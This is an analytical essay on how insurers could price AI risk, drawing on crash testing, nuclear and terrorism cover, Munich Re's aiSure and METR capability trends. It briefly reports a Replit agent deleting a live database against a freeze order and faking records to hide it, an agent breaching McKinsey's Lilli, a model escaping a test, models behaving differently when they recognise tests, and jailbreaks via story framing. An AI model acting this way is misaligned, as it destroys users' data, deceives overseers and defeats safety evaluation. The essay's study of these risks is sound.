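Known AI losses range from a few hundred dollars in the Air Canada chatbot case to $1.5 billion in Anthropic's copyright settlement. Trout and colleagues describe cases in between, including that of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google over false claims in its AI search results. The company says those claims cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues also expect that some lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

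An insurer can't calculate an average claim from these cases because they mix a court award, an allegation and some forecasts, and involve different kinds of harm. Many other cases end in private settlements. Public databases of AI incidents rarely include the cost in dollars. They also omit some failures, because an AI agent can produce plausible but wrong work without anyone noticing. American consumers filed about 800 AI lawsuits in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024. Even if every one had become an insurance claim of the same kind, there would be fewer than 1,082 claims.

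AIUC tried to measure whether AI is becoming more reliable using public data. It combined reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and misuse figures from OpenAI and Anthropic into one index, and compared this with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, but usage grew so much faster that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. This rate still fell under almost every choice of which data to leave out.

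The size of the fall is much less certain. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and news reports, so it grows when the public pays more attention to AI and may miss failures that no longer seem newsworthy. Companies that search harder for misuse find more of it. The number of lawsuits depends partly on what lawyers think they can win. AIUC's only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation reports and actions rose 5.1-fold while its daily messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 percent. These figures also don't show whether the remaining incidents are getting more expensive.

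### What underwriters know about their customers

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, surveyed its members in mid-2025 because it had no claims data on AI. It received 144 responses, 94 percent of them from underwriters. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer. The association explained that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little information about it when they sell a policy.

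The association had written 65 scenarios but got enough responses to analyse only four, and none of these drew more than 19. Respondents were most concerned about professional indemnity insurance, which covers firms such as accountants and lawyers against claims over bad advice. For a scenario in which AI gave a client wrong advice, 58 percent of respondents (about 11 people) thought the loss might reach the full policy limit.

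For the same scenario, a third of respondents didn't know whether customers were testing their AI adequately, yet only 11 percent called customers' risk management inadequate. Respondents seem to have trusted precautions they hadn't seen. Trout and colleagues contrast this confidence with a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Lloyd's survey asked about a much broader range of AI.

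### Adverse selection

An insurer that can't tell careful customers from risky ones may attract mostly risky ones, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose half of an insurer's potential customers test their AI carefully and have expected losses of $5,000 a year, while the other half have expected losses of $25,000. The insurer can't tell which are which, so it charges everyone $15,000. The careful companies don't buy the policy because it's a bad deal for them. The insurer is left with customers who cost $25,000 each and has to raise its price or lose money.

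Similar AI systems can have very different safeguards. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to get several developers' models to reproduce copyrighted texts. The results differed widely, although the models were about equally capable and recent. An insurer that priced the models by general ability would have missed most of the difference.

CSIS considers this lack of information the most basic obstacle to AI insurance and thinks that fixing it would make the other obstacles easier to overcome. But adverse selection may be weaker in practice than in theory. Trout notes that people who buy more insurance against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, and that overconfident people buy too little insurance. The most reckless AI companies might not want a policy at all.

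Compulsory insurance keeps careful drivers in the pool. Insurers can also let customers prove that they are careful. Trout cites an American study in which safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and then became 30 percent safer. An AI insurer could offer a discount to companies that let it test their systems. It could learn something about a company's risk from the company's willingness to be tested, even before seeing the results.

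### Ways to set a price

Insurers can start with losses that people cause without AI. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the client probably loses about as much as they would from an accountant's mistake, and insurers have decades of claims against accountants. Those claims help insurers estimate the cost of an error but not how often AI will make one.

Experts can write scenarios for rare events, such as a faulty update at a large model provider, and estimate the probability and cost of each. A scenario is useful for pricing only if it specifies which customers the event would affect and which policies would pay. Even then, the probability is a judgement that insurers cannot check against past claims.

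A causal model calculates how an event would produce losses. For hurricanes, insurers simulate storms and use physics to estimate the damage to buildings. For pandemics, they model how diseases spread, and for cyberattacks, they use maps of computer networks. Such models can cover events that have never happened, but Trout calls them inherently speculative when there is little data. A causal model of AI risk would need to represent how one error passes from an AI model to the companies that use it and then to the people harmed.

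Insurers can also add a surcharge because they don't know the risk. In the example of 300 companies without a claim, an expert might put the claim rate at 0.2 percent, for an expected loss of $2,000 per policy. A cautious insurer might charge $10,000 because it couldn't rule out a rate of 1 percent. That would protect the insurer but drive away customers who know they are safer. Competition can push prices down. Besides winning customers, Trout says, cheap policies let an insurer in a new market collect claims data before its rivals do.

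Finally, insurers can use test scores in place of claims. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that, in simplified form, is

premium = cost per incident × chance of an incident × usage × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Deliberately attacking the system helps estimate the worst loss, and testing it under normal conditions helps estimate how often it fails. Price adjustments reflect the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and accumulation risk.

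For example, suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a year and gets 2 in 1,000 seriously wrong in tests. If 1 in 1,000 of those wrong answers led to a claim costing $50,000, the insurer would expect two claims and $100,000 of losses a year. If adjustments raised that amount by 40 percent and the insurer set aside 10 percent of the premium as profit, the premium would be about $156,000.

The share of wrong answers that lead to claims is the least certain number here. If it were 1 in 100, the premium would be ten times as high, and testing the chatbot can't show which figure is right. But the insurer doesn't need that number to compare two chatbots that do the same job. If one makes half as many serious errors as the other, and the errors are equally harmful, its premium should be about half. Test scores are therefore more useful for rewarding the safer product than for setting the overall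 level of prices. Insurers could still use them to encourage safety, as long as the tests reflect real use.

Without good tests, insurers would probably set prices by the customer's size and industry. Trout accepts this but argues that crude prices still help, because a company that uses AI more would pay more and might cut back its use. But a company that improved its safeguards would save nothing, so the insurer would have to require particular safeguards as a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use more than a password to log in.

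### How Munich Re insures a model's accuracy

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured AI errors since 2018, when it covered a fraud-detection model. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, one version of its product, aiSure, backs a guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers, and another covers a company's own losses from AI that it uses.

The parties first agree on a measure of performance, such as the share of fraudulent payments that the model catches. Munich Re checks how the vendor built the model, whether the training data were representative, and how the vendor monitors and updates the model. Munich Re then uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. According to Emerj, an AI research company, Munich Re estimates a probability distribution for the agreed measure and uses it to set the guaranteed threshold. More accurate and stable models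 get lower premiums.

The insurer pays when the model misses the threshold, whether or not anyone hacked the system, and the customer doesn't have to prove negligence. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its model will stop 99 percent of attempted fraud by value, and a bank faces $100 million of attempts in a year. Under the guarantee, up to $1 million can get through. If the model stops only 98 percent, the bank loses $2 million, and a contract that covered the shortfall would pay $1 million.

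The threshold depends on the job. The podcast Data Science Conversations cites a 99.9 percent guarantee for detecting card fraud and a 100 percent guarantee for finding faults in solar panels. Carrier Management (2022) describes cover for TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric-car batteries without a manual test. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the specialist insurer Mosaic began offering AI vendors up to €15 million of cover using aiSure in February 2026. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the company sets a separate threshold for each model and guarantee.

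This approach works because a narrow model can produce a loss history before anyone insures it. Each payment eventually turns out to be fraudulent or genuine, and the bank knows how much it lost. A model that made one mistake in 1,000 decisions would make 1,082 mistakes in about 1.1 million decisions, which a large card company processes in less than a day. Munich Re can therefore estimate the error rate far more precisely than an insurer that waits for liability claims.

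The estimate holds only while conditions stay similar. A presentation from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguishes two ways they can change. Under covariate shift, the model receives different inputs, for example when a bank's customers start shopping abroad. Under concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something different, as when criminals learn to make their payments look normal. Data Science Conversations mentions house-valuation systems that lost more than $300 million because they didn't adjust when prices fell. Past accuracy would have been a poor guide to that loss, and a fall in house prices could cause many valuation models to fail together.

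A general-purpose model is harder to insure this way because its users can ask it almost anything. The clinic's chatbot might answer 99 percent of patients' questions correctly, but its errors could range from harmless to fatal. Doctors might also disagree about which answers were correct. The insurer could learn little from an overall accuracy score about what the errors would cost.

Munich Re says it can insure any type of model, including generative AI, and sells liability cover for false answers and copyright infringement. This may be workable even for a general-purpose model, because one used only to sort mortgage applications has a measurable error rate, whatever else it can do. Whether the risk can be priced depends mostly on how narrow the job is. But a guarantee for one job is weak evidence of the model's safety in another, so this kind of insurance would produce many private assessments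 of particular uses, whereas IIHS can publish one rating that applies to every car of the same model.

Munich Re also describes aiSure as suited to frequent, small losses, which is where Trout expects insurers to add least to safety.

### Lessons from other risks with little history

Insurers have priced some rare risks successfully. They began covering satellites in 1965, when very few had flown. Underwriters could study the design of the rocket and the satellite, they knew soon after liftoff whether the launch had worked, and the insurer's loss could not exceed the sum insured. Satellite cover is therefore more like aiSure than like liability cover for a general-purpose model.

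Nuclear power is a better test of pricing catastrophes. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000. In 1992, an analysis of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

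This is impressive, but it doesn't show that insurers had measured the risk precisely. Premiums usually include an extra charge for uncertainty, so they can imply a higher accident rate than the insurer expects. Insurers also limited how much they would pay, and after adjusting for inflation, their maximum cover has barely risen since 1957.

The evidence on individual reactors is more relevant to AI. American Nuclear Insurers, the industry's liability pool, employs engineers who inspect and score each plant and adjust its premium. Their scores correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with the industry institute's safety index. Engineers can apparently tell safer plants from more dangerous ones without waiting for meltdowns, though they know much more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about how AI fails.

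Insurers did much worse at pricing terrorism risk. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. Chicago's O'Hare Airport then had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Insurers now use terrorism models, which underwriters distrust but consider better than nothing.

Life insurers had planned for epidemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Insurers that covered business interruption had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed. Insurers with "silent" AI cover, where the policy doesn't mention AI, could also have to pay for losses they didn't expect to cover.

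Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing risks they recognise but can't measure well (known unknowns), but do badly with risks they haven't thought of (unknown unknowns). Governments and financial markets also failed to foresee the September 2001 attacks and the lockdowns, so Trout doesn't think another institution would have done better.

The distinction is useful but easier to draw in hindsight. American insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 because earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they had failed to imagine its possible scale or to charge for it. An insurer today might likewise know that AI agents can make mistakes without considering what would happen if thousands of them made the same one.

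Trout therefore thinks that identifying new risks is valuable in itself. Before the year 2000, widely publicised fears about computers misreading the date led insurers to exclude the resulting losses and press customers to fix their systems. Some kinds of AI accident have also been identified, although their probability is unknown. About seven months before the Hugging Face breach, Trout published the example of a model escaping from a test. An insurer could have asked about containment without knowing the exact probability of an escape.

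### Who would report AI incidents?

A shared database could give insurers more data for pricing AI risk. Trout and colleagues want insurers to combine their customers' records with public reports. Each entry would describe the system, its foundation model, the kind of harm, the cause and the estimated cost. They also want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run a voluntary, anonymous database that developers, their employees, deployers and insurers could report to.

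CSIS also proposes a database at NIST, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. CSIS calls this the cheapest of its recommendations and says the others depend on it. Aviation is an encouraging precedent, but pilots who report near misses have a personal interest in safer flying, whereas an AI company may see only the risk of a lawsuit in reporting.

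American competition law doesn't prevent insurers from pooling claims data. The main obstacle is that each insurer hopes its own data will help it win customers. Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes so quickly that private data will soon lose their value. That means insurers give up less by sharing their data, but it also makes the shared data less useful.

Voluntary reporting would probably miss the incidents that matter most. Developers have little reason to disclose near misses that could hurt their reputation, and insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them in court. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to require reports of severe incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires such reports for some uses of AI and from providers of general-purpose models, but much of the information will go only to regulators. Insurers would need at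 least an anonymised version to use it for pricing.

Small deployers might struggle to write detailed reports, but they often know what an incident cost, while the developer knows more about what the model did. A good database would need information from both, as well as data on how much people use each model. HLDI can calculate a loss rate because it knows how many cars of each model its members insure and how many claims they receive. An AI model with 50 reported failures could be safer than one with 10 if people use it a hundred times as much. Model providers and cloud companies hold most of the usage figures, so insurers can't build an AI version of HLDI from their own claims alone.

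## Do AI models change too fast to be rated and insured?

A claims database helps insurers set prices only if the products they cover next year resemble the ones they covered last year. Carmakers usually sell a design for several years, so claims have time to build up and a crash rating stays accurate. AI developers release new models every few months, and their customers can change a model's permissions within hours.

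### How long a car rating lasts

Bank of America's analysts track the share of a carmaker's sales volume that new models or generations replace each year, according to The Autopian. Digital Dealer reports that this share has traditionally been about 15 percent, which means an average design stays on sale for six or seven years. The bank forecast only 11 percent for 2026 and 2027, or about nine years per design.

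IIHS therefore doesn't need to retest every car every year. Under its *Verified manufacturer tests* rules (2024), IIHS asks each carmaker what will change in the next model year and checks the answers against public sources. A rating carries over unless a substantial design change would affect it. IIHS can also extend a car's crash rating to a version sold under another name if the structure, restraints and weight are much the same, but never to a fully electric version.

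If a carmaker improves a part during production, IIHS can limit an award to cars built after the change. According to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards*, the redesigned Kia Telluride qualifies only if it was built after June 2026, because earlier ones had worse headlights.

Claims also have time to accumulate. HLDI usually combines three model years. Its *Bodily injury liability coverage* (December 2025) covers the 2022–24 models. If a carmaker redesigned a car during that period, HLDI counts only the years since the redesign (Automotive Fleet, 2010). IIHS's *Insurance losses by make and model* says past losses are good predictors for current cars that haven't been substantially redesigned. If carmakers replace models that make up 15 percent of their sales each year, about 85 percent of next year's new cars will have designs that insurers already know.

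Bad car ratings last too, which gives carmakers a reason to fix the car. In 2025 the Jeep Wrangler could not win an award because of poor results carried over from earlier models, according to FenderBender's *2025 Tesla Model Y and the 2025 Volvo XC90*. An AI developer with a bad rating might only have to wait a few months for its next model to make the rating out of date.

### Fourteen months of Claude Sonnet 4.5

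Anthropic regularly retires older models, and requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. According to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list compiled from developers' notices, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and announced a year later that it would retire the model on 30 November 2026.

The table lists them with some of Anthropic's other releases. A "by" date means the model was available by then but may have come out earlier. Most of these dates come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list kept by a nonprofit that measures what AI can do. The October date comes from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

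| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| By April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet available |
| By August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 available |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 released |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 released |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 released |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview announced, with restricted access |
| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 available |
| 30 September 2026 | Two months' notice that Sonnet 4.5 will retire |
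| By 30 October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 available |
| 30 November 2026 | Retirement date for Sonnet 4.5 |

Anthropic sold at least six versions of Opus between August 2025 and October 2026. Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, about as long as HLDI needs to collect claims on one model year of cars. A clinic that bought a one-year policy on 1 January 2026 for a chatbot that used Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic would have had to switch models before the policy ended.

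A model's name is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Two versions of Opus might behave almost identically in a clinic. But according to oaoage, Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 1 December 2026, so a company that took no action would then be using a different model under the old name.

### How quickly agents are improving

METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time. An early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of over five hours. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, with a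 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate depends on the starting date. The table shows how much the horizon would grow in a year, based on doubling times from METR (2026).

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | About 17 times |

Trout and colleagues used a doubling time of about four months, which implies eightfold growth in a year. Growth has continued since their July 2026 report. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models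 do worse on judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. An insurer covering professional advice should therefore be careful about relying on a trend in software tasks.

The doubling time is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

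However, a tenfold increase in time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models made the easier increase between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain part of the rapid growth since 2023.

### What this does to last year's claims

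Suppose an insurer uses claims from 2025 to price policies that cover 2026. On average, a claim is 12 months older than the day of cover it helps to price. If agents' time horizons double every four months, they would grow eightfold in those 12 months, and 64-fold from the first day of 2025 to the last day of 2026.

Losses may not grow as quickly. If customers kept giving agents the same jobs, newer agents would fail less often, and a price based on last year's claims would be too high. If customers instead gave agents longer jobs as soon as the agents could complete half of them, failures would stay common and each might cost more. The insurer can't tell from the time horizon alone whether its price is too high or too low.

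In AIUC's data, incidents doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold, so it matters whether an insurer charges per company or per use. If these rough figures are right, and the customers and the cost per incident stayed the same, a fixed premium per company based on the previous year would have raised half of what the insurer needed, while a premium per use set the same way would have raised more than twice what it needed. Trout and colleagues recommend tracking usage for this reason, but they also warn that the largest losses seem to be growing, partly because AI's capability is improving faster than its reliability.

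Fast change lets safety improvements reach users sooner. Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of developing a product, releasing it and learning from its use takes about 8 months for AI agents and 10 years for cars. Automatic braking takes decades to reach most cars on the road, whereas an AI developer can give every customer a safer model within months and retire the old one. A testing institute could therefore make AI safer much faster than IIHS did with cars, if its tests kept up with new models.

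Keeping tests up to date with AI models would be hard. IIHS's first frontal test separated good designs from bad ones for about 18 years, until virtually every car from the 2013 model year onwards earned a good rating. METR introduced its time horizons in March 2025, and by May 2026 it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In January 2026 it had increased the number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31. An evaluation also takes METR at least one to two weeks, and in May it had no results for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR measures capability rather than safety, but a safety institute would have to keep up with the same release schedule.

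### One model, many risks

An insurer covers a deployment, which includes the model, its instructions, the tools it can use, the data it can access and the people who check its work. Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives 2,000 seriously wrong answers a year, and a nurse who reads every answer catches 95 percent of the seriously wrong ones, so 100 reach patients. If the clinic stops the checks, all 2,000 reach patients, and the risk grows 20-fold even though the model hasn't changed.

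Permissions can matter as much. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database after users had told it to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover this up. An agent that could only suggest changes could not have deleted anything. They also describe an autonomous agent that broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, within two hours. The agent could then have changed Lilli's behavior by rewriting its instructions, without replacing the model.

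The software around a model can also make it more capable. According to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, much of the practical improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from products such as Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. This is an observation by users. METR found mostly small differences when it ran the same models in its own testing system and in one from the UK AI Security Institute, but both systems were built for evaluating models, so the results don't show how much a commercial product adds.

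Cars vary in use too, and a sports car is riskier with a teenager driving than with a parent. HLDI adjusts its results for the driver's age, the car's location and several other factors, so that insurers can separate the car's effect on risk from the driver's. Insurers could try to do the same for AI, with one rating for the model and a separate price based on how each customer uses it. They would need records from many deployments of the same model before it was withdrawn. They would also have to allow for customers who change the product, which few drivers do.

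The deeper difficulty is deciding when an old rating still applies. IIHS can carry a rating over because its engineers know that a new radio won't affect a crash test and a new door pillar might. Nobody can yet predict with similar confidence which changes to an AI system will affect its safety, so a cautious tester would have to repeat the test after almost any change.

### Ways to keep cover up to date

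Under the annual policies Weil proposes, a developer could release a new model without buying new cover. Insurance for workplace injuries already works this way. An employer pays a premium based on its expected payroll, and the insurer corrects the bill at the end of the year.

An insurer could base its price on AI usage instead of payroll. In October 2026, Anthropic launched a tool that reports business customers' usage and cost by model, and those customers could share the figures with an insurer. But payroll is a good guide to risk because an hour of roofing is about as dangerous in December as in January, while an hour of an agent's work may become more dangerous if the agent gains permission to spend money during the year. Correcting the price at the end of the year also does nothing to prevent accidents earlier in the year.

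Weil would therefore have the insurer reassess a developer during the year for a new training run, the publication of a model's weights, or the discovery that a model is more capable than the insurer's evaluation had shown. The insurer would handle ordinary updates through its usual monitoring. It would not be stuck with January's price and conditions until December, but the developer would be less certain of its cover, since the insurer could raise the price or add conditions just before a launch.

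The workload looks manageable for frontier developers. Two-week evaluations of the six Opus versions in 15 months would have taken 12 weeks in total. What triggers an evaluation matters more. An evaluation triggered by public release would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test, while one triggered by the training run might have come in time. A trigger based on capability works only if someone tests for that capability, and METR's experience suggests that the tasks in good tests soon become too easy.

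The policy could instead require deployers to notify the insurer when they give an agent new tools, stop checking its work or let it move money. These changes are easy to list in a contract but hard for an insurer to see. A company might not realize that a small change by one employee required notice, and could find out only when the insurer disputed its claim.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat their tests during the policy so that scores stay current. The obstacle is cost. If a thorough test cost $5,000 and an insurer ran it every three months, testing would add $20,000 a year to the cost of each policy. That is nearly twice the $10,300 break-even price in the earlier example of independent $1 million losses. The extra $20,000 would be trivial for a company buying $100 million of cover, so repeated testing would probably start with large customers.

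Trout and colleagues expect the work to become cheaper once cloud companies and model providers send insurers data on how customers use AI and whether their safeguards are switched on. The data would reveal many changes that a yearly questionnaire misses. But customers would have to share sensitive information, and insurers would rely on evidence from some of the companies whose products they were judging.

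Another option is to rate a company's safety practices instead of its products. A developer's rules for testing models, limiting access and responding to incidents may outlast several models, so the rating could stay useful for longer. The nuclear industry's institute already grades how operators run their plants. But a developer can follow good procedures and still release a dangerous model, and a clinic couldn't tell from the developer's good grade whether its own chatbot was safe.

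IIHS relies on a carmaker's record in a more limited way, accepting a company's own data on automatic braking only if several of its models have already scored well, and very little from a manufacturer it has never rated. An AI institute could similarly let developers with good records submit their own results for minor updates, and save its own testers for major releases and unfamiliar companies. It would still need to check some of those updates itself, because a good record with earlier models is weaker evidence when the next model can do much more.

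## Can a standard safety test for general-purpose AI be defined?

Even an institute that could retest every new AI model on time would need a test worth repeating. In a crash test, every car goes through the same scenario and engineers take physical measurements. A second test gives much the same result, and cars that do well have fewer deaths on the road. All of these are harder to achieve for general-purpose AI, some much more so than others.

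### What a crash test measures

IIHS's roof-strength test, which it ran until 2022, was one of its simplest. A machine pushed an angled metal plate down on one side of the roof, and engineers divided the peak force by the car's weight. A ratio of at least 4 earned a good rating, 3.25 an acceptable one and 2.5 a marginal one. IIHS's *About our tests* gives the example of a 2010 Buick LaCrosse, whose roof withstood 19,571 pounds, or 4.90 times the car's weight. Anyone with the same equipment and another 2010 LaCrosse could check that result.

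The frontal tests involve more judgement. Sensors record the forces on the dummy's head, neck, chest, legs and feet, and technicians put greasepaint on its head and knees to show what those parts hit. Engineers also look for near misses, because a real person may be taller than the dummy or sit differently.

IIHS has checked how repeatable its tests are since the 1990s. *Repeatability of Frontal Offset Crash Tests* (Meyerson, Zuby and Lund, 1998) compared pairs of vehicles of the same model. When engineers later repeated the small overlap test on six midsize models, the least consistent damage measurements differed by 4 to 8 centimetres, but no car would have received a different rating.

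Even a well-designed crash test supports only limited conclusions. IIHS found a 12 percent lower risk of death in cars rated good in the small overlap test and an 11 percent lower risk in cars rated acceptable, so the top two grades are hard to tell apart on the road. Buyers also can't use frontal ratings to compare a small car with a large one, because a heavier car hits the barrier with more energy.

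### A product with no fixed use

A car has to protect the people inside it in a crash, whatever its owner uses it for. A foundation model might answer patients' questions at a clinic and write software at a bank, and a tendency to get drug doses wrong matters only at the clinic. In July 2026, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that testing a foundation model alone cannot show whether a particular deployment is under control. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a tester would have to specify the whole deployment, including its spending limits and the points where a person must approve an action. This conclusion is right, although AIUC benefits from it because it sells tests of deployments.

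The wording of test prompts is also hard to standardize. A crash engineer sets the speed to 40 miles an hour, but an AI tester has to choose among countless ways of making the same request. Someone might ask directly what dose of a painkiller is lethal, claim to be a nurse, or hide the question in a short story, and a model that refuses the direct question may answer it when it appears in a story. The industry consortium MLCommons has one benchmark for ordinary risky requests and another for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

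Tools complicate the scenario further. One of AIUC's examples is an agent that issues an unauthorized refund. A tester has to connect the agent to a payment system, or a convincing copy of one, and try to get it to issue such a refund.

Safety tests are easier to repeat on AI models than on cars. IIHS wrecks a car in each crash test, whereas a tester can put thousands of questions to the same model again and again. The official MLCommons safety test has 12,000 private prompts in each language. If a model gave no harmful answer to any of them, a tester could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind was below about 1 in 4,000. That is a precise result, though it would still allow up to 250 harmful answers per million such requests. It is much harder to know whether real users ask similar questions than to measure how often the model fails on the test's own.

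### Do better scores mean fewer losses?

AI tests have to cover harms that are hard to compare, from offensive language to help with biological weapons, whereas crash tests measure bodily injuries. Nobody has agreed on how to weigh leaked medical records against a wrong dose of medicine, for example. Insurers could use the cost of claims as a common unit, but this would give no weight to harms that nobody has to pay for.

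A test that counted only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused every question. A clinic would soon stop using such a chatbot, so a good test also has to measure how useful the answers are, and somebody has to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety.

There is little evidence that higher scores on AI safety tests lead to lower losses. Trout and colleagues report that successive models have scored better on benchmarks of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Over the same period, the worst incidents became more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Both trends can occur together because people trust better models with more important work. An insurer that looked only at the average score would have missed the growth in the largest losses.

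Researchers could look for a link between test scores and claims as HLDI does for cars, by comparing claims from AI deployments with good and poor scores. If 1 percent of the deployments with good scores and 2 percent of those with poor scores led to a claim each year, researchers would need about 2,300 deployments in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The deployments would also have to do similar jobs, and most would have to keep the same model for the year.

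### Designing to the test

Within four years of the first small overlap tests in 2012, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. IIHS tested only the driver's side, because a car always has a driver but not always a passenger. In 2016, it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side.

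IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on both the driver's and passenger's sides. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor on the passenger's side, where the barrier pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side. The Nissan Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off. These two vehicles had visibly different structures on each side. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also did much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver's side.

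This wasn't quite cheating, because IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that would get safer cars on sale sooner. The RAV4 also did about equally well on both sides in the older moderate overlap test. IIHS explained that many cars are sold worldwide, and countries where the driver sits on the right run that test on the other side. No other organisation ran the small overlap test. Several testers with slightly different methods are therefore harder to design around than one.

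IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and the following year it required at least an acceptable result for its highest award. According to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), none of the first cars rated had a marginal or poor structure, although five had airbags that protected the passenger's head inconsistently. These were different models from the small SUVs, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure the improvement exactly, but IIHS noted that some carmakers had clearly responded to its warning.

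AI developers can improve a model's test score without making the model safer. If the questions are public, they may end up in the model's training data, and the model can learn the answers without behaving any better on other questions. IIHS can publish its crash protocols in advance because a carmaker still has to build a car that survives the crash. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps the other 12,000 private. This protects the test, but outsiders can't check the quality of the private questions.

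Benchmarks also stop separating models once nearly all of them score close to full marks, as happened with IIHS's older crash tests.

Research in 2026 found that AI models sometimes recognise tests, a problem that keeping the questions secret doesn't solve. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. Crash testers don't have this problem, because a car crumples the same way in a laboratory as it would in the same collision on a road. AI testers can make their scenarios more realistic and compare the results with records of real use, but they would need the developer or deployer to share those records.

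### How IIHS rated driving software

Partial driving automation is the closest thing to general-purpose AI that IIHS has rated. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise steer within a lane and keep a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The risk depends on both the software and the person supervising it, as with many AI agents. The maker can also change the software after selling the car.

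IIHS tested the safeguards against misuse rather than the quality of the driving. It announced its criteria in January 2022 and said that no system then on sale met all of them (IIHS, 2022). The ratings did not cover how well a car's cameras or radar identified obstacles.

To test whether a system noticed an inattentive driver, engineers covered the driver-facing camera, hid the driver's face, and had the driver look down or take both hands off the wheel. In hands-free cars, the driver also held a foam block about the size of a phone. A system should give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds after the driver stops paying attention. Within 20 seconds, it should add a third kind or start an emergency slowdown, and it must start slowing the car within 35 seconds. It also shouldn't switch on if the driver's seat belt is undone or automatic braking is off.

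IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) gives the results for 14 systems from nine carmakers. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The best, Lexus's Teammate, began its alerts after 4 seconds and started slowing the car after 16. Each category had at least one system that did well, so IIHS concluded that the others could be fixed with existing technology, in some cases with a software update.

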